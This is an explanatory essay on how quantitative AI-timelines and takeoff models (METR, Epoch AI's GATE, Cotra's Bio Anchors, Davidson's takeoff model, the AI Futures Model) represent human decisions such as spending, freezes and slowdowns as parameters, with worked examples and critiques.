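# Whether human agency and choice can be represented as parameters in quantitative models of AI development

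## What the models contain and what is in dispute

Quantitative models of AI development use equations to turn assumptions about money, computer chips, researchers and the difficulty of research into forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Some also estimate the effect on economic growth. These forecasts depend partly on human decisions, such as how much a company spends on its next system, whether a government limits it, and whether the people involved stop. Modellers mostly represent these decisions with numbers. Critics argue that numbers cannot represent choice, motivation and agency, or at least not for long.

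### Inputs, outputs and users

The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is small enough to describe almost whole. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do; R&D is research and development.) Its central equation gives the speed at which AI software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how much a given amount of computing achieves, and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI already does. Dividing L by 1 − f assumes that people move to the tasks AI cannot yet do, so once AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice the people. The exponents α and ζ set how much progress extra labour and computing produce, and β sets how quickly further improvement gets harder.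 In a second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as C × S grows, so better software automates more research, which in turn improves the software faster.

METR enters values for L and C for each year, draws the other values at random from ranges it considers plausible, and runs the equations repeatedly. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research and development by 2032.

The product C × S is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same test score with half the arithmetic, the same machines provide twice the effective compute. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model by the research institute Epoch AI, cites studies in which the computing needed for a given score halved every 9 to 16 months. The paper also calls the measure crude because it combines improvements that reduce the computing needed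 for old tasks with breakthroughs that make new tasks possible.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how forecasters arrived at this measure in stages. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the computing power of computers with that of the brain and forecast human-level AI for 2010. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a brain, and counted better algorithms as extra computing. Her median date was 2050. Later models added the feedback from AI doing AI research.

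The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its model to forecast dates for milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff. *GATE* produces paths for economic output, consumption, investment and the share of work that AI automates. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its input values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses", and METR says much the same of its own. According to METR, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether progress on longer tasks speeds up, can shift the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

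*GATE*, which Epoch AI wrote for policymakers, economists and AI researchers, lets users cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can enter values for an earlier model and see how the graphs change, alongside a summary of 10,000 randomly sampled sets of values. Such forecasts also reach politicians. In a 2025 interview, US Vice-President J.D. Vance alluded to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of runaway AI progress, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, citing the *Guardian*.

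### A milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute

Suppose a milestone, such as an AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher, needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Increased spending by companies multiplies effective compute by 2.5 each year, and better hardware and algorithms multiply it by another 4, so it grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the milestone arrives in 3 years.

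Now let companies freeze spending at the end of year one, on their own initiative or under orders. Effective compute has grown tenfold by then, and a hundredfold increase is still to come. Only the 4-fold yearly gain from hardware and algorithms continues, so the rest takes log 100 / log 4, or about 3.3 years, and the milestone arrives after about 4.3. Other decisions at the same moment give other dates:

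| Decision after year one | Yearly growth from then on | Milestone arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 2.5 × 4 = 10 | after 3 years |
| Raise spending fivefold a year | 5 × 4 = 20 | after about 2.5 years |
| Freeze spending | 1 × 4 = 4 | after about 4.3 years |
| Stop all work | 1 × 1 = 1 | never |

The difference between the rows came from a decision, as every row uses the same equation. Next year's effective compute equals this year's multiplied by growth from spending and growth from technology.

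The example's figures are invented but not outlandish. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) gives 3.5-fold. The same page puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year. For algorithms, the halving times in *GATE* imply efficiency gains of 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold a year, and METR assumes 5-fold for early 2026. Multiplying the hardware and algorithm rates would give 2.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, a range that includes the example's 4.

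A real freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress as well, because experiments cost money, and METR's equation includes computing power as an input for that reason. The example leaves out this link so that the effect of the decision is easier to see.

### Parameters, constants and variables

The 2.5 in the example is a parameter, a number that a model takes as given and that affects its output. Effective compute is a variable, a quantity whose value changes during the calculation. A constant is a parameter that the modeller assumes stays the same over time and across circumstances. The 2.5 is a constant in the three-year forecast. In the forecast with a freeze it drops to 1, so it is still a parameter but no longer a constant. Much of the hostility to using "parameters" for human behaviour is directed at the assumption that they stay constant.

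Models mix fixed values with values that change over time. In METR's model, α, β and ζ are constant, but computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. *GATE* uses one constant for how easily AI can substitute for human labour, but acknowledges that the true pattern is probably more complex and changes over time.

A forecaster can revise a parameter even when the quantity it represents has not changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long AI takes to double the length of coding task it can manage, from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder needs, from three years of human work to one. These revisions helped to bring his median date forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. They were changes in his estimates, whereas a spending freeze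 would change the quantity being estimated. Both kinds of change would look alike on a chart of successive forecasts.

Modellers also have to say which quantities they set by hand. CORE Econ's *Economic models*, a unit of an open economics textbook, calls a quantity exogenous if the modeller sets its value and endogenous if the model determines it. Spending in the 1,000-fold example is exogenous. Investment in *GATE* is endogenous because the model solves for the path of investment that yields the most valuable stream of consumption.

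The equations alone do not determine which variables are given and which are solved for. The lecture notes *Models in Economics* take a two-equation model in which taxes determine how much people consume, then treat consumption as given and solve for taxes. The algebra is valid, but it leads to the absurd conclusion that people raise their disposable income by consuming more. Reversing the 1,000-fold example is more sensible. A government that wants the milestone to take five years can treat the date as given and solve for spending. Growth of about 4-fold a year reaches 1,000 in five years, and technology alone supplies that, so spending must not grow. Spending growth, previously an input for predicting the date, is now an output the government can use to decide what to do.

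The same notes use "parameter" more narrowly, to mean an exogenous number that doesn't change when government policy does. Economists also call this a structural parameter. The growth of AI spending would be a poor candidate, since a government could try to change it.

### Choice, motivation and agency

The board of an AI company might have to decide, at the end of year one, whether to freeze spending or carry on. Its choice is the option it takes when others are available. Its motivation is whatever moves it towards one option or the other, such as profit, fear of a rival or worry about an accident. Agency is the capacity to form aims, deliberate and act on them, including the capacity to change course. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency* likewise treats human agency as a practical capacity to carry out autonomous choices. A board with agency can ask whether the milestone is worth reaching,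 or think of an option that nobody had put on the agenda.

A modeller can easily record the choice as the drop from 2.5 to 1. Motivation is harder to represent, because the modeller has to specify what the board wants and how it acts on what it wants. Agency is harder still, because a model normally fixes the aims and the list of options in advance, and an agent can revise both. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, wants to use the concept in agent-based models (simulations built from many interacting individuals), but thinks that both the theory of agency and its application in these models still need to advance. The modeller also has to decide whose agency to represent. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, and "the company decided" usually covers a board, its investors and many engineers who might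 have refused.

Longterm Wiki's *Human Agency* also calls human agency a parameter, but it belongs to a separate debate. It defines agency as the degree of control that people keep over decisions affecting their lives, and it asks whether AI will erode that control. Agency there is something AI affects, whereas in the dispute over forecasting models it is one of the causes of how AI develops, so answering one question does not answer the other.

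### Three claims about choice

People who object that nobody can model human choice may mean any of the following:

- (a) Choice cannot be formalised at all.
- (b) A modeller can formalise it, but no fixed number for it stays valid.
- (c) An observer can put a number on it, but the number is useless or harmful to those who decide.

The unqualified form of (a) is already hard to defend, because the spending freeze was easy to put into the equation. But the drop from 2.5 to 1 represents the result of a decision, and a defender of (a) can say that nothing in it corresponds to the deliberation itself, in which people weigh reasons and revise their aims. The dispute is then about whether a forecast needs the deliberation or only its outcome, and no record of forecasting errors will settle that.

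Past errors do bear on (b), which accepts all the arithmetic. On this view, a growth rate of 2.5 reflects what companies did under the beliefs, incentives and rules of the years when it was measured, and may not hold the year after. Economists know this problem well. Ouliaris's *Economic Models*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, lists policy decisions such as tax rates among the inputs that a model need not explain. It also describes economists who build equations largely from experience with past data. These equations may well predict better in the near term, but they often cannot show the effect of a new policy because they do not account for how people change their behaviour in response.

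Claim (c) would hold even if the probability were right. Suppose a well-informed outsider puts the chance of a freeze at 20%. Averaging the two dates gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.3, or about 3.3 years, but the milestone arrives on that date in neither case. An investor might still find the 20% useful, but the board cannot use it to decide whether to freeze. If board members come to regard carrying on as settled, the forecast may have helped bring that about. Saffron Huang makes this kind of criticism of *AI 2027* in the conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, objecting that readers cannot see where their own decisions come in.

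The three claims are easy to confuse. When a forecast fails after a change of policy, the failure is evidence for (b), but critics cite it as proof of (a). Modellers who point to the spending parameter give a reason to doubt (a) but don't address (c).

### Leaving choice out

A forecast from a model that leaves out a decision still makes an assumption about that decision. The three-year date holds only if nobody freezes spending or stops work, so anyone who quotes it without qualification is in effect assuming that the chance of a freeze is zero. CORE Econ makes the general point that holding a factor constant differs from ignoring it, since that factor may turn out to explain what people later observe.

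Forecasters often state the assumption of no deliberate slowdown in words beside the equations. METR expects any reasonable model to put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a clause is honest, but it leaves the human choice that critics ask about out of the calculation, and readers can't tell from the clause alone whether the chance of a slowdown is 2% or 40%.

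This partly answers the critics. It shows that a forecaster has to assume something about decisions, which is a problem for anyone who wants an unconditional date and no parameter for choice. But the assumed number may not represent choosing, and the board may not be able to use it.

Others would leave choice out because they think it makes little difference. The founders of the start-up Mechanize argue in an essay that incentives and technical possibility largely fix the course of a technology, whatever particular people decide. On that view, the 2.5 describes the market as a whole, and if one company's board froze its spending, rivals would make up most of the shortfall.

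## Human decisions entered as assumed numbers and rules

A modeller who thinks that decisions matter can estimate what companies, investors and governments will probably do and enter the estimate in the model as a number or a rule. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who both worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in different ways. Cotra assumed a path for future spending, while Davidson used a trigger that makes investment speed up. The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts on the condition that nobody holds back AI development, so its calculation leaves out the decision whether to do so.

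### Cotra's willingness to spend

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "Bio Anchors" (short for biological anchors), forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra began with the number of arithmetic operations needed to train such a system. Nobody knew that number, so she estimated it using biological comparisons, including the computing a human brain does while it grows up and all the computing animal brains did over the course of evolution. She then projected how many operations developers could afford for the largest training run in each year. On this method, the chance that somebody can train transformative AI by 2040 is the chance that it requires fewer operations than developers could afford for a training run that year.

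What a training run can afford is a product of three quantities:

effective compute of the largest run = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

The last two are technical. Spending stands for a decision, namely how much a company or government would put into a single training run once it thought the result might be transformative. Cotra assumed $1 billion in 2025, a doubling every two years after that, and a ceiling at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With t for the year and money in 2020 dollars:

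spending(t) = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025) / 2) and 1% × GDP(t)

If that economy is the United States, with a GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020 and growth of 3% a year, spending reaches the ceiling in about 2042. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

Cotra based the ceiling on what countries had spent on very large projects, such as the Manhattan Project, and assumed that a society convinced of AI's importance might spend on a similar scale. She considered tying the ceiling to world output but used national GDP, because she expected the whole world to cooperate less closely than a group the size of a nation, and because national GDP gave her more precedents. The 1% is therefore an analogy about political will. It could hardly have been measured, because no AI company in 2020 had spent close to $1 billion on a training run.

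Effective compute is the product of spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs (if these are continuous rates, under which 28% means 1.32-fold growth a year). Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) puts Cotra's rates at about 28% a year each, or 84% together. When spending reaches its ceiling, its growth rate falls to 3% and the total to 59%. Effective compute takes about 2.7 years to grow tenfold at 84% and about 3.9 years at 59%. Companies would therefore reach any given compute requirement roughly 3 to 4 years sooner if they spent ten times as much as Cotra assumed in every year, and 3 to 4 years later if they spent a tenth as much.

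Smaller changes matter less. Davidson gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years instead of two, and at that rate spending would reach its ceiling in about 2047 instead of 2042. He also sets the ceiling for a single training run at about 1% of world output, roughly four times Cotra's, which would bring a late forecast date forward by a little over two years.

Informed people have disagreed about this number by much more than tenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute put related questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Their answers on willingness to spend differed substantially from Cotra's, as Hadshar (2023) reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In the format of Cotra's spreadsheet, their spending path starts at $35 million in 2025 and doubles every 8.4 years. The largest training run in 2040 would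 then cost about $120 million, compared with $181 billion on Cotra's path. At Cotra's rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, closing this 1,500-fold gap would take about 13 years. Epoch AI's recent figure for the growth of training costs, 3.5-fold a year, is higher than the growth rate in either path but much closer to Cotra's.

### Davidson's "wake-up"

Cotra's spending path rises at the same pace regardless of how much AI systems impress people. Investors presumably adjust their spending as they see what AI can do, and Davidson wanted his model to reflect that.

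In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. His Full Takeoff Model still multiplies spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. It adds equations from growth economics for how research spending improves chips and software, and for how AI speeds up research by automating some of the tasks.

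Before AI became that capable, Davidson thought, important people would "wake up" to what it could earn. By these he meant the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. He wrote this into the model as a rule:

- while AI can readily automate less than 6% of cognitive tasks, investment grows at a slow rate;
- once AI can readily automate 6% or more, investment grows at a fast rate.

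"Readily" means a firm could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year, and Davidson weights each task by the wages people earned from it in 2020. At wake-up, annual growth in the people and equipment devoted to hardware research rises from about 4% to 17%, and annual growth in software research staff rises from 20% to 25%. World spending on computing doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit of about 10%.

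The rule makes the decision partly endogenous. The model calculates when wake-up happens from how capable AI has become, but people's response is exogenous because Davidson chose the 6% and all the growth rates.

He estimated the growth of world spending on computing from three ranges: 15–30% a year, based on the revenue of TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips; 20–30%, based on munitions production in the Second World War and discounted because chips are harder to make than shells; and 10–25%, based on the time it takes to build a chip factory. He averaged the midpoints and got 22%. For hardware research, he relied partly on how fast American spending on defence and space research grew after the war. He describes the numbers in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The documents give different figures for the growth of the largest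 training run's share of chips: 72%, 75% and 110% a year in continuous terms, of which only the last amounts to a tripling.

The 22% reflects how fast the industry can design and build chips, because Davidson assumes that this, rather than money, limits the supply of computing after wake-up. The human part of the rule is a switch from ordinary interest to an effort comparable to wartime mobilisation. The evidence for that switch is Davidson's view of how people would respond to AI worth trillions of dollars a year.

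Each year's delay in waking up puts off the end point by about six months, if effective compute grows at Cotra's pace before wake-up and at the pace in Davidson's simplest calculation just afterwards. Cotra's pace is 0.36 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and Davidson's is about 0.7, so a year asleep adds about half as much growth as a year awake. This holds only while the largest training run can still take a bigger share of the world's chips. After that, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and being awake makes much less difference.

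Compared with Bio Anchors, faster growth in spending on the largest training run moves the whole model's forecast date about two years earlier, and the help that early AI systems give to research and the economy moves it about six years earlier. Davidson also varied each parameter between a cautious and an aggressive value and listed the seven that affected takeoff speed most. The list includes the computing needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, the returns to software research, and how much the tasks that AI cannot do slow down the rest, but it does not include any rate of investment growth.

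The test was too narrow to show that human decisions matter less than technical facts. Davidson's cautious and aggressive values for investment all describe a world that tries to build AI quickly rather than one that stops. The 6% trigger also allows only one response to suddenly seeing what AI can do, which is to pour money into it. A government might instead be alarmed and restrict it. Davidson says that his final probabilities make no adjustment for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution about catastrophe.

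He also lists as a limitation that the model contains no incentives, only "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes when the world wakes up. If AI companies could not capture much of the value they created, they might fail to raise the money for larger training runs even after the world had woken up. Epoch AI later built *GATE* partly to replace such assumptions with investors who respond to expected returns.

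### How the spending numbers turned out

By 2026 there were several years of data to compare with these numbers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, examines why a report that got so much right put its date around 2050, when most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The post relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements.

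Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson's assumptions about willingness to spend and the price of computing were "pretty close", and that they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI measured |
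| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is the expected 3.6 divided by the 1.3 for algorithms.) On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the error. The other quarter comes from spending, chip prices and the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 5.4 years at the expected pace and 2.9 years at the measured pace. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for AI that could automate the whole economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He then added his own estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation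 and moved the date to about 2030.

The expected 3.6-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the 84% a year that Davidson read off Cotra's spreadsheet, which gives only 2.3-fold. If the lower figure is correct, the forecast fell even further short, but we still can't tell which input caused the error.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019, matching a well-known image classifier from 2012 took 44 times less computing. The computing needed had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had risen by about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test with a clear score but not at a transformative system that does not exist yet. The argument was sensible, but it moved her number in the wrong direction. She had also warned that she had spent less time on this input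 than on any other.

Another disputed technical judgement was Cotra's guess that the algorithms of the day were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Cotra based it partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

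Over five or six years, a number set by hand for what companies would choose to spend held up better than a number for technical progress. This counts against the expectation that the human parameters will fail first, but it is a single case over a short period. Spending never approached the 1% ceiling and no government halted a training run, so Cotra's claim about how far a society would go remains untested.

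The line between human and technical inputs is also less clear than the table makes it look. Algorithms improve because companies hire researchers and pay for experiments, and in Davidson's model each doubling of cumulative research spending produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If that relationship is right, a threefold improvement every year requires research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year. Davidson had assumed growth of 20–25%. Some of the error about algorithms may therefore have come from misjudging how much companies would decide to invest in research.

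Alexander has also considered the opposite case, in which the willingness to invest collapses. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he guessed that this would delay AI development by "a year or two". He supposed that Google would hire its rivals' researchers, buy their data centres cheaply and carry on a little more slowly. Another commenter replied that a crash would also stop people building chip factories, so the supply of new computing would stop growing. Alexander said that he had not thought about it much. Like Davidson's 22%, his guess is a number for a human response, but less work went into it.

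### The AI Futures Project's condition

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 and its August 2026 update assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The model still needs yearly figures for computing power and staff, much as METR's smaller model does, but it has no parameter for a decision to develop AI more slowly.

The forecasters stipulate that every company that could slow down chooses not to, and that every government lets them continue. This allows them to argue about the technology without also having to predict what politicians will do.

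To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to adjust a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown for the chance that one occurs. Suppose such a forecast gives a 50% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2029, and that a slowdown would delay the milestone by two years. With a 2% chance of a slowdown, the probability for the end of 2027 falls only from 50% to 49%. With a 40% chance, it falls to 30%, because only the 60% of cases without a slowdown can still produce the milestone in time. The probability for the end of 2029 then becomes 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%.

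This effect is large, but some technical assumptions have a larger one. In METR's example, changing a single parameter moves the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and few people expect a deliberate slowdown to last 21 years. Readers can change the values of the technical parameters that the AI Futures Project publishes, but they have to work out the effect of holding back separately. The group's story *AI 2027* does include a decision about holding back, in the choice between its two endings.

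The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If a company pauses training for a few weeks and the milestone arrives late, the forecasters can say the condition did not hold, and critics can answer that a few weeks is too short to count as a substantial slowdown. Cotra's spending path is easier to test, because anyone can compare its $1 billion for 2025 with what companies spent.

### A show of hands

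A modeller can also ask other people for the missing number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, once asked roughly 100 people to estimate, by a show of hands, how many months ahead of its rivals the leading AI company would be and how much of that lead it would give up to make its AI safer.

Together, the two answers give the length of a delay. A company that is six months ahead and gives up half its lead spends three months on safety instead of going faster, and it still finishes first. The size of the lead is a matter of competition, which outsiders can partly observe. The share given up is a matter of motivation, because it depends on how the company would weigh safety against winning when it could have some of both. Asking for that share is about the most direct way to turn such a choice into a parameter.

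Multiplying the room's average answers can give the wrong average delay. Suppose half the room expects a lead of 12 months and thinks the company will give up none of it, and the other half expects a lead of 2 months and thinks the company will give up all of it. The average lead is 7 months and the average share given up is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a delay of 3.5 months. But half the room expects no delay and the other half expects 2 months, so the average expected delay is 1 month. Calculating this correctly requires recording each person's two answers together, which counting raised hands one question at a time does not do.

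The questions also limit the delay to the length of the company's lead, because a company cannot give up more of its lead than it has. This makes sense for one company acting alone while its rivals continue. It leaves out a pause that a government orders or that all the leading companies agree on, where no company has to give up any of its lead. The answer would therefore probably be too low as a general estimate of how long people might delay AI.

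The people polled by show of hands were guessing about somebody else's decision. They may have known the companies well, but the result is still an average of outsiders' opinions, and its precision, whether in months or as a share, comes from the averaging.

### Judgements presented as measurements

In June 2025 the physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a forerunner of the AI Futures Model. The main objection was that the model's parameters were judgements presented as measurements. A reader who sees equations, code and thousands of simulated futures is likely to assume that the result came from data. If it came from a few guesses, the equations and simulations make those guesses look better founded than they are.

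The most criticized example was an assumption about how the length of tasks AI can manage grows over time. The model gave considerable weight to a curve in which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. A forecaster who picks this curve determines most of the forecast before entering any data about current systems. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 10T. With a first doubling of five months, AI can therefore manage tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, whether it starts with tasks of an hour or a second.

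This parameter doesn't represent a choice, so the objection isn't specific to human agency. But parameters that stand for decisions are more vulnerable to it than most. Researchers can keep measuring how fast task lengths double, but nobody can yet measure when AI reaches 6% of cognitive tasks, and Davidson says that quantities of this sort are mostly not straightforward to measure. Researchers also can't repeat the decision to freeze spending a hundred times to see how often it goes each way.

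A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective made a harsher version of the complaint, suggesting that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. On this view, if she had got the rate of algorithmic progress right, she would have changed some other parameter to keep the date respectable, without meaning to deceive anyone. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to choose that rate, because there was only one suitable study at the time, and that most of her other inputs turned out to be accurate. The commenter answered that she did have room, since she later shortened her forecast by changing about five other things. I find it hard to see how either could prove the point, and the commenter concedes that the suspicion is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

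Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, has answered this kind of criticism in online discussion. He argues that forecasting when advanced AI will arrive is important, and that anyone who wants to include all the significant factors has to estimate several of them by intuition. He thinks it is still better to publish the attempt, because a model, unlike a bare opinion, shows readers how the forecasters reached their view. He adds that intelligence analysts and forecasting tournaments also rely on intuitive estimates, and people find them useful. A more rigorous model would have taken much longer to build, and he doubts it would have led to a very different conclusion.

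Lifland gives good reasons for making the guesses, but critics also objected to how they were presented. One critic in the same discussions wanted the public write-up to open with the assumptions that dominate the result and with tests showing how the result changes without them. Another accepted forecasting by intuition but objected to precise medians, arguing that a forecaster who cannot say why the median should be 40 rather than 50 should report the whole range between them. By that standard, Cotra would say that spending reaches its ceiling somewhere between 2042 and 2047, since there is little reason to prefer a doubling time of two years to one of two and a half. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, made a related criticism of Bio Anchors. He argued that the model was too confident because Cotra had entered the halving time of computing prices and the rate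 of algorithmic progress as single fixed values. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

titotal objected most strongly to people basing decisions about their own lives on models like this one. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, accepts much of the technical criticism but points out that people have to make those decisions anyway. Someone who ignores a flawed forecast and plans for an ordinary career and retirement is also betting on a date, usually a late one, without giving better evidence for it. The same is true of a government that waits for a better model before it acts.

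I think this is right, but a flawed model can still be worse than none, because it can lead people to a worse bet than they would otherwise have made. The superforecasters' spending path would have done this to anyone who relied on it. The case for Bio Anchors is that Cotra wrote down each assumption separately, so Crox could later find the one that had failed and replace it with a measurement. He could do this for algorithms because Epoch AI had collected the data. No such measurement exists to replace the guesses about the 6% at which investors take notice or the share of its lead that a company would give up.

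## Human decisions derived from goals, rivalry and simulation

Modellers cannot look up what share of its lead an AI company would give up to make its system safer. Instead of guessing, they can specify the company's goals and options, then calculate which share serves those goals best. This makes the decision endogenous, but modellers must still enter numbers by hand for what people want and believe.

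### How much to invest in AI

The simplest version has only one decision-maker. In *GATE*, an imaginary "social planner" runs the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how much of the world's computing goes into training new AI and how much into running the AI that already exists. Investment leaves less to consume now and more to consume later, when AI does more of the work. The planner chooses the path that maximises

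∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

where c(t) is consumption per person in year t and g is population growth. The other two symbols stand for attitudes. β is impatience, and at Epoch AI's default of 5%, next year's satisfaction counts for about 5% less than this year's. η is risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When η is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same satisfaction whether the person is rich or poor. At higher values, such as the default of 1.45, it adds less for the rich.

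These two numbers determine how much the planner invests. By a standard result in economics, the planner keeps investing as long as the last dollar earns at least β + η × (growth of consumption per person) a year. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the required return is 5% + 1.45 × 2%, or 7.9%. If AI makes consumption grow by 20% a year, the required return rises to 34%, because people who will soon be much richer have little reason to go without now. Raising η to 3 lifts the 34% to 65%, while cutting β to 3% lowers it only to 32%. During an AI boom, risk aversion therefore affects the planner's choice far more than patience does.

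Epoch AI took its value for η from research on households. A review of 2,735 estimates of how readily people shift spending from one year to another implies about 1.7 for the United States. Epoch AI chose a lower value because households in richer countries shift their spending more readily, and people in the model soon become rich. The 5% for β comes from the rates at which developed countries discount future benefits. Those rates usually already account for people being richer in the future, which η covers separately, so 5% may make the planner too impatient.

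An economist would still prefer these parameters to Cotra's assumed path for spending. A tax on computing hardware would presumably leave people about as patient as before, so patience is a better candidate for a structural parameter than spending growth.

The planner invests far more in AI than real investors do. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that the optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI and its partners had promised $500 billion for their Stargate data centres, a fiftieth of that amount. Making the planner underestimate the returns to research tenfold barely changed the figure. When Potlogea and Ho also made the planner unsure whether AI would ever automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far more than anyone invests.

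They suggest several reasons for the gap, including fear of future regulation or taxes, conformism, and a bias towards expecting life to go on as normal, but cannot say which matters most. They also take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That reading treats the planner's choices as recommendations. As a forecast of what investors would choose, the calculation failed badly, and Cotra's assumed path for spending on training runs was much closer to what happened.

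One problem is that no real actor makes all the decisions the model assigns to its planner. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out competition between AI companies, and Ben Golub, who reviewed it, pointed out that the planner's solution is not a proxy for what a market would do.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

The planner in *GATE* never has to consider whether AI might kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, made that the whole problem. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by g = 10% for each year that society runs it, and each year also carries a risk δ of human extinction. Society picks the number of years, T, that maximises expected welfare:

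e^(−δT) × (N / ρ) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. N is the number of people, ρ is impatience, and u is each person's satisfaction from consumption, which starts at c₀ and grows while the AI runs.

It is worth continuing as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below g/δ. Jones puts a year of life for an average American at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so the value today is about 6. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and society runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years' consumption. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ:

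| Risk aversion γ | Years society runs the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 is enough to change the outcome from accepting a one-in-three risk of human extinction to running a short and fairly cautious trial. When γ is 2, people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth and have more to lose by dying. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and society never starts using AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

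Impatience has no effect here, because N/ρ multiplies the gains and the losses alike. It does matter in Jones's fuller model, where society accepts or rejects a single immediate risk of extinction in exchange for a better future. The direction of its effect depends on whether AI also reduces mortality. If γ is 2 and the AI would bring unlimited consumption, society should accept a risk of up to 7.1%. Greater patience lowers this limit to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. But if the AI would also halve the death rate, the same increase in patience raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

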